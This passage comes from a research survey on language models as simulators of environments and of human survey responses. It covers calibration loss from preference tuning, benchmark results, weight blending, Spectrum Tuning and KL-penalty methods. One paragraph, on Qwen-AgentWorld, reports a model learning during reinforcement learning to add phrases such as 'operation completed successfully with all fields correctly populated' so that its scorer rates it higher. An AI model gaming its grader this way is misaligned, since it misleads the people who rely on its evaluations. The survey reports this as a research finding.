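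|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After SFT | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, tailored reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The small model scores almost as well as GPT-4 in the last column, but it remained far behind on transitions that changed the state, where reinforcement learning improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points. The figures imply that about 59% of all transitions left the state unchanged, so a program that always copied the current state could score about 59% overall if it also got the reward and completion right. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) had called even GPT-4 an unreliable simulator, based on its results.

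The same approach improved predictions of how web pages change. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that were correct with the share of actual changes the model predicted, rose from 49.9% after SFT to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. An agent that used these predictions to choose its actions completed 14.3% of tasks, up from 12.1%.

Exact matching penalises harmless differences in wording. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards predictions that are close in meaning to the true state, using a separate network to compare the two texts. But two texts can be close in meaning and still lead an agent to act differently. For example, a predicted search page might omit only the product the agent needs.

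*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) therefore rewards predictions that would lead an agent to the same decision. A fixed reference agent reads the true state and the predicted one, and the reward depends on how likely each makes the next action in the recorded sequence:

reward = −|ln P(action | true state) − ln P(action | predicted state)|

Suppose the recorded action is to click on a product, and the agent has an 80% chance of doing so on the true page. The reward is −3.7 if the predicted page leaves out the product and the chance falls to 2%, but −0.06 if the page uses different words and the chance is 75%. According to the survey, this method preserved the accuracy of single predictions and substantially improved consistency over whole tasks. But a prediction can earn a high reward and still omit something that a different agent would need.

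When an environment follows exact rules, a language model can also write a program that simulates it, instead of predicting each state itself. The program gives the same result every time and developers can inspect it, but they need a new one for each environment.

### When several outcomes could follow

A narrow distribution does little harm when an action has only one possible result, as in the example of opening a drawer. When several results are possible, a reward for exact matches favours a model that always predicts the most common one.

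Suppose a booking tool confirms 70% of requests, reports that the event has sold out for 20%, and times out for 10%, and the model can't tell which will happen. It will be right 70% of the time if it always predicts a confirmation, but only 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time if it produces each result at its true rate. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the model towards always predicting a confirmation, and an agent that practises with that model simulating the tool will never learn to deal with a failed booking. SFT uses log loss, which favours the true rates.

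This problem affects many text environments because, according to the survey, they rarely have a single correct next state. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, the trained model's reasoning included several possible user replies, but it then predicted just one. An agent that saw only the final prediction wouldn't get the model's information about the others. Developers could ask the model for the possible replies with their probabilities and have software draw one, as with simulated survey respondents.

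### What tuned models get wrong

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 uses of software tools. Each model saw the complete current state and the tool's code, so it didn't need to remember earlier steps. It then had to predict the tool's message and every change to the stored data.

The models were right at least 99% of the time when the data should have stayed the same, but when it should have changed, they got the complete new state right only 10% to 23% of the time. With five changes, no model was right more than 4% of the time. Some errors were unavoidable, because a model can't predict the exact time a tool will record from the computer's clock. But models also missed side effects they could have worked out from the code.

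A model can predict the environment's message correctly and still get its state wrong. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong predictions for actions that made three or more changes still included exactly the right message. For example, a simulated shop could confirm that an order had been cancelled without returning the item to stock. The agent would not notice the error until a later step depended on the stock level.

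As in *From Word to World*, a small base model did better after training. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B-Base predicted the complete state correctly in 45.3% of cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models. It still failed on nearly all actions that caused five or more changes.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) shows how much extra training can help larger models. The team continued pretraining on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other environments, along with other texts, then applied SFT and reinforcement learning. A language model compared each prediction with the real response and scored it out of 100. Training raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 47.7 to 56.4 and a 397-billion-parameter model's score from 54.7 to 58.7. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6.

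In a separate experiment, the developers limited reinforcement learning to terminal commands. The score for terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and scores in three other environments rose by 5 to 12 points, so reinforcement learning can improve predictions even in environments it doesn't cover. But the reward and the test used the same five criteria, so part of the gain may come from writing what the scoring model rates highly. During training, the model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. The developers partly countered this with automatic checks that such phrases couldn't affect.

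### Does better prediction explain better agents?

Some developers train an agent to predict its environment before training it to act. Li and colleagues report that this improved results on SciWorld by 15%. But the extra training might help for reasons other than better predictions.

To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, with three versions of the same reinforcement learning. The first rewarded predictions that resembled the true next state, the second rewarded predictions that resembled a real state from a different moment, and the third gave rewards at random. The table shows the results in ALFWorld when the agent could see a list of allowed actions.

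| Reward | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next state | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched state | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Rewarding mismatched states made the model much worse at prediction, but the model kept most of its improvement in solving tasks. All three kinds of training made the model compare more possible actions and repeat itself less. So an agent's success at tasks is weak evidence that it has learned to predict its environment.

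The random rewards raised prediction accuracy by 7 points in ALFWorld and lowered it by about 3 in SciWorld. Rewarding true states in SciWorld raised it from 36.7% to 71.7%. So reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily damage a model's predictions of an environment, and its effect depends heavily on what it rewards. But Che and colleagues started with a tuned model, so their results don't show how the original tuning affected its predictions.

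### Do models expect actions to succeed?

A tuned model might predict too many successes because its training favours helpful, positive answers, but the evidence is mixed. In *EnvSimBench*, all seven models correctly left the data unchanged after each of 20 failed actions, and six of them reproduced the exact error message at least 80% of the time. However, the models could read the tool's code, which made the failures easier to predict.

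In *From Word to World*, simulated success rates were too high in some cases but not others. In TextWorld, all of GPT-4o-mini's games succeeded in the Qwen simulation, but only 69% succeeded when the researchers replayed the actions in the real game. In ALFWorld, the average success rate across agents was 58% in the simulation and 59% on replay. Both results come from a base model fine-tuned on recordings, so preference tuning can't have caused the exaggeration in TextWorld.

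*OptimismBench* (2026) compares base and tuned models more directly, though it tests judgements about scenarios rather than predictions of the next state. Models estimate the probability that something will succeed and, separately, that it will fail. Consistent estimates add up to 100%, and a systematic departure from that total shows a bias towards one outcome. Tuning reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models but increased optimism in all four pairs of Llama models, so its effect seems to depend on how developers tune a model.

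Training data can also bias a model towards predicting success. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a video model that was prompted with the statement that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but generated a video of the robot lifting it. The paper attributes the error to training videos in which robots mostly succeed. Text models could acquire the same bias from recordings of capable agents, which is one reason to include failed attempts in the training data, as Li and colleagues did in *From Word to World*.

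### Diffusion models as predictors

Most language models write from left to right, which can cause contradictions when a later part of the text is already fixed. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) gives the example of a refund tool whose response must end with the status "error". A left-to-right model may write that the refund went through before it reaches the status. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks for the missing tokens and fills them in over several steps, so it can use the error status from the start and make the other fields agree with it.

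The researchers trained diffusion models and left-to-right models on 239,403 recorded interactions from nine environments. Diffusion models with 8 billion parameters produced more coherent predictions than left-to-right models with up to 35 billion. Agents trained in the diffusion models' simulations improved by up to 47 percentage points in three environments that the simulators hadn't trained on. Human raters gave the simulations average scores of 4.25 to 4.75 out of 5 for realism, correct outcomes and usefulness for training.

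The advantage in the refund example depends partly on the order of the fields. If the tool reported its status first, a left-to-right model could use the status too. The gains for agents are also hard to interpret because even random rewards helped in the experiment by Che and colleagues. The comparison of predictions is stronger evidence for the diffusion design, but it concerns how a model generates text, not whether preference tuning makes its predictions worse.

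## Can the lost predictive ability be restored or preserved?

Researchers can restore much of a tuned model's lost predictive ability if they have its weights. Blending them with the base model's weights makes the tuned model less overconfident, and further training on human answers can make it match people better than the base model does. Someone who can only send prompts can restore less. Developers could also prevent some of the loss during reinforcement learning, but researchers have mostly tested methods for this on math and similar problems rather than on predicting people.

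### Varying the prompt

A researcher who needs only population totals can ask a tuned model for percentages. For studies that need a separate answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt. For each request, software randomly picks one of four orders for the answer options, one of three wordings of the question and one of three positions for the person's description, which gives 36 versions of the prompt. The person's details stay the same in every version.

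On the 100 Pew questions, this lowered GPT-4o's average total variation distance (TVD) by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, without any extra requests. Asking the model directly for the percentages was still much more accurate, with a TVD of 0.22.

Almost any added variation would have lowered the TVD. In the 70/30 survey, replacing a model that always answers A with a coin toss would lower it from 0.30 to 0.20, although a coin toss contains no information about people. A lower TVD with varied prompts might therefore reflect real differences between people or only added noise.

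Comparing simulated Democrats with simulated Republicans gives the best evidence that varying the prompt does more than add noise. Noise would affect both parties alike, so it shouldn't make the differences between them more accurate. With varied prompts, the correlation between the simulated and real party differences rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of questions on which the difference had the right direction rose from 64% to 76%. Perhaps a fixed prompt hides weak leanings. If a model leans slightly towards A for one person and strongly for another, it may always answer A for both, and reordering the options may change only the first person's answer. Jang and colleagues don't explain why the order matters so much.

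Their other tests are less convincing. When the prompts were varied, Qwen3-8B's combined answers moved closer to the percentages it stated when asked directly, and the TVD between them fell from 0.507 to 0.291. But random noise would probably have reduced this distance too, because the fixed-prompt answers varied so little. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect. This shows that trivial edits don't change the answers, but it doesn't show that larger edits add information. A stronger test would replace some of the fixed-prompt answers with random choices until they varied as much as the varied-prompt answers, then compare the accuracy of the two sets.

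Varying the prompts may improve the totals, but some of the resulting variation comes from the model's sensitivity to layout. A simulated voter may change sides because the options appeared in a different order, which is a problem if the voter's later behaviour depends on that answer. Varied prompts also can't produce an opinion that the model would never express.

### Blending base and tuned weights

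A deeper remedy is to average the weights of the base and tuned models:

blended weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × tuned weights

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the tuned model, and blending the two requires no further training. We saw earlier that models between these two points sample from stated distributions more accurately than fully tuned models. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested whether such blends are also good at other tasks. They mostly used a version of the formula that follows a curve between the two sets of weights, but straight averaging gave similar results.

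The table shows their results for Gemma 3 12B. The first two columns give accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU-Pro, the difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. The third shows how often the model followed instructions on IFEval, and the last gives a safety score (higher is better) from ToxiGen, a test for toxic language.

| λ | Accuracy | ECE | Instructions followed | Safety score |
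|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.13 | 26.6% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.40 | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An even blend removed about half of the calibration error that tuning had added, and it was more accurate than either original model. Changing the temperature couldn't have improved accuracy, because it never changes which answer the model ranks first. Hu and colleagues found that blending helped larger models more, and they suggest an even blend (λ = 0.5) as a default. They don't have a full theory of why blends can beat both originals.

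Hu and colleagues argue that calibration and accuracy needn't conflict, and the first two columns support this. The other two columns show that blending can weaken instruction following and safety. The even blend followed instructions far less often than the tuned model. At λ = 0.9, the blend followed them almost as well as the tuned model but lost most of the gain in safety. Hu and colleagues say that no blend is less safe than the public base model, but the Qwen2.5 7B blends scored about 58 or 59 on ToxiGen, slightly below the base model's 60.

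The trade-off was milder in Llama 3.1 8B. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, a blend with λ = 0.9 had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.198 for the tuned model. Their accuracy was about the same (51.0% and 50.7%).

Blending also improved predictions of human behavior. On SimBench, the best blend scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model. The gain over the tuned model is small, and part of it may be luck, since picking the highest-scoring of several blends tends to overstate its performance. To avoid this bias, a researcher would need to choose λ on one set of questions and test it on another.

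### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning on survey results can add information about people, whereas blending only uses what the two models already contain. In 2025, Suh and colleagues (in the SubPOP project) and Cao and colleagues trained models to match the distribution of answers in each group. The prompt gives a group's background and a question, and training adjusts the probabilities of the answer-option tokens.

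This method needs survey data, so a researcher might do just as well to report that data directly. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, compare the two approaches, which they say earlier work often failed to do. They took 20 questions from each of five large surveys, trained models on a small random sample of the respondents and treated the full survey as the truth. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the full survey, where lower is better.

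| Source of the estimate | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model without training | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| Small survey sample alone | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Direct fine-tuning on the sample | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution shift alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Direct fine-tuning improved greatly on prompting, but only slightly on the sample itself, and for Llama it was slightly worse than the sample.

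Distribution shift alignment, the paper's own method, adds a second round of training. Suppose the sample contains many older men from both cities and villages, but only a few young women from villages. The method estimates how answers differ between city and village by comparing all the groups that are otherwise alike. It then applies that difference to young women in cities to improve the estimate for young women in villages. The method therefore assumes that the difference between city and village is the same whatever a person's age or sex. It needed 53% to 69% less survey data to reach the same accuracy.

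An ordinary regression can also combine information across groups, so it would be a stronger baseline than the raw sample. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the language model's knowledge of people.

The language model's value is clearer when nobody has answered the question yet. Huang, Li and Shao also trained models on part of the World Values Survey and tested them on new questions, new populations or both. Compared with prompting, direct fine-tuning lowered Qwen3 32B's average distance by 32%, and distribution shift alignment lowered it by 38%. Most of the improvement in this test could therefore be achieved by direct fine-tuning on human answers.

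Both rounds of training minimise KL(model ‖ target), the direction of KL divergence that some researchers blame for mode collapse. Because the target is a varied set of human answers, the model doesn't collapse. This supports the argument by GX-Chen and colleagues that the target matters more than the direction of the divergence.

### Centaur

Binz and colleagues applied the same idea to psychology experiments with Centaur. They fine-tuned Llama models on Psych-101, a large collection of laboratory experiments, and computed the loss only on the participants' responses. *SimBench* tested the version based on Llama 3.1 70B on a wider range of surveys and decisions. Centaur scored 8.54 and Meta's general-purpose tuned version of the same model scored 16.56, both better than the base model.

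General tuning did best on questions where people mostly agree, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to predict divided answers. General tuning predicted better overall, but part of its lead may come from the researchers having the generally tuned model state percentages. Centaur's training on laboratory experiments may also have taught it little about opinion surveys. *SimBench* suggests combining the two approaches.

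### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained models on many kinds of variation at once. Their collection of more than 90 tasks includes survey answers from individuals, poems in a given form and numbers drawn from a random distribution. They reserved some tasks, taken from separate sources, for testing.

Each training example starts with a description of a task, followed by several outputs in random order. It might describe a person and then list that person's answers to a series of questions. The model trains with ordinary log loss, but only on the outputs. It predicts the first output from the description alone, so its loss is lowest if it gives each possible answer the right probability. It can also use earlier outputs to predict later ones, which teaches it to adjust to a particular person or source. The model trains on the data only once,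 because repetition could make it overconfident.

The researchers compared three model families, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the table gives averages over all three. The first row shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence) from the target distributions, most of which come from people. Lower values are better. The other rows show the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts at tasks such as listing items of a certain kind.

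| Measure | Base | Tuned | Spectrum, from base | Spectrum, from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from target | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Different valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |
| Different valid answers, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 | 45.2 |

Spectrum Tuning matched the target distributions better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Without examples, fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid, so they gave few different valid answers. The tuned models' answers were mostly valid but repetitive.

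The last column is the most relevant to whether tuning destroys predictive ability. When Sorensen and colleagues applied the same training to already tuned models, the resulting models matched the target distributions as well as those trained from the base model. The test tasks came from different sources than the training data, so the training can't simply have supplied the answers, and the tuned models must have kept much of the relevant knowledge. But the recovery wasn't complete. When these models predicted new outputs from earlier ones, their loss was 8% higher on multiple-choice tasks and 5% higher on free text than when training started from the base model.

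The researchers used token probabilities for every model. This puts ordinary tuned models at a disadvantage because, as we saw earlier, large tuned models do much better when they state percentages. The comparison with base models is fairer, since token probabilities work well for those models.

Better probabilities also don't imply much better guesses about individuals. Given a person's earlier answers to the World Values Survey, the Gemma model after Spectrum Tuning predicted the next answer correctly 42.6% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the base model and 40.4% for the tuned one. Their average losses were 1.36, 1.50 and 4.10, respectively. The tuned model's loss was much higher because it was far too confident when it was wrong.

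Models trained with Spectrum Tuning are weaker assistants than ordinary tuned models. On general tests of ability, they performed about as well as their base models and generally worse than ordinary tuned models. They also often ignored exact requirements, such as a five-word limit.

### Preserving variety during reinforcement learning

An early way to prevent the loss was to mix pretraining text into RLHF. OpenAI did this in a version of InstructGPT by adding a term to the RLHF objective:

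new objective = RLHF objective + γ × average log probability of pretraining text

A larger γ gives more weight to predicting ordinary text, which reduced the damage to InstructGPT's scores on public benchmarks. But benchmark accuracy doesn't show that the model's probabilities remained correct. The added term also applies to documents rather than to answers to users' questions, so it doesn't directly protect the range of those answers.

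In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead train the model to keep its own earlier answers likely. Before reinforcement learning, they sample several of its answers to each problem. During training, they reward success on problems the model rarely solved, without penalising it for changing. On problems it almost always solved, they penalise it for making its earlier answers less likely. They report that ordinary reinforcement learning left models able to solve only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Their method solved more math and database problems than standard GRPO, both on the first attempt and within several attempts.

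This success concerns variety among correct solutions. The method trains the model only on correct answers, so it would not help preserve the mistakes that a simulated student should make.

The difference between variety and fidelity is even clearer in Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. For each problem, they sample a group of answers and add a penalty that pushes the model's relative probabilities towards a target based on their rewards:

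target for an answer = exp(its reward/α) / sum of exp(reward/α) over the group

If three answers have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and α is 1, their targets are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The two good answers get equal targets even if people give one of them ten times as often as the other. The standard KL penalty would ideally keep their original ratio. Equal targets encourage a model to explore several good solutions, but they could make it worse at simulating people.

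The method improved solution quality on a set of hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, scoring 43.9% compared with 40.1% for GRPO. Although the paper calls the method "distribution matching", the distribution comes from rewards, not human behaviour.

### Conditional KL penalties

A proposal from October 2026 comes closer to what a simulation needs. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, separate the loss of variety into two parts. If a model is right with probability a, the entropy of its answers is

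entropy = h(a) + a × entropy of correct answers + (1 − a) × entropy of wrong answers

where h(a) is the entropy of whether the answer is right. Suppose correct answers have an entropy of 10 nats and wrong ones 30. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the total falls from 20.7 to 12.3, although the correct answers are as varied as before. A drop in total entropy can therefore mean only that the model makes fewer mistakes.

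An ordinary KL penalty discourages changes in both the total probability of correct answers and their probabilities relative to each other. A conditional KL penalty discourages only changes in the relative probabilities. Suppose two correct answers start at probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05. Raising them to 0.40 and 0.20 incurs no penalty because their ratio stays the same, but moving them to 0.59 and 0.01 does.

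In tests on math problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the conditional penalty allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary penalty that kept correct answers about equally varied. The tests used only this one small model and had no human distribution for it to match.

Huang, Yan and colleagues also suggest why training narrows a model more than its objective requires. If a developer repeatedly samples answers from a model and trains it on them with equal rewards, no update favours any answer on average. But chance makes some answers more common in each batch, and the next batch comes from the changed model. They prove that under certain conditions the expected entropy falls. Methods that reduce random variation in the updates should slow this.

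A conditional penalty might suit simulation if developers counted every plausible, in-character answer as correct. Training could then teach the model to stay in character and use the right format while keeping the proportions of opinions found in the starting model's answers. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the method would also preserve any errors in those proportions.

Another option is to reward a set of samples for matching a distribution, since a reward for single answers can't encourage the right proportions. Jang and colleagues propose this, along with a loss that trains the model to match any probabilities stated in the instructions, but they haven't tested either idea.

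### Using separate models to predict and to act

Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that one model can't both give the best single answer and cover the full distribution of answers well, because the two goals conflict too much. If so, developers could use a separate model for each. A base model could write a simulated person's replies, while a tuned model prepares the prompts and interprets the results.

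This avoids the loss instead of repairing it, but the researcher has to run two models and discard more unusable text. A base model also lacks a tuned model's safety training, so it may write abusive replies. Those could be realistic in a simulated argument, but a developer wouldn't want to show them to users.

The main obstacle is access to model weights. The studies of blending and Spectrum Tuning used Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, whose developers released both base and tuned weights. The Allen Institute's OLMo models also include versions from the stages in between. Sorensen and colleagues note that many companies restrict access to the base versions of their proprietary models, and Hu and colleagues point out that nobody can blend a model available only through a company's interface. If a developer releases only the tuned weights, researchers can't use blending, which needs both versions,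 but they could still fine-tune the model on human answers.

Most users of the strongest proprietary models can therefore only change the prompt. The models' developers could do more without publishing weights, for example by offering a version trained to predict people. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether a company could offer such a version and keep its safety constraints.
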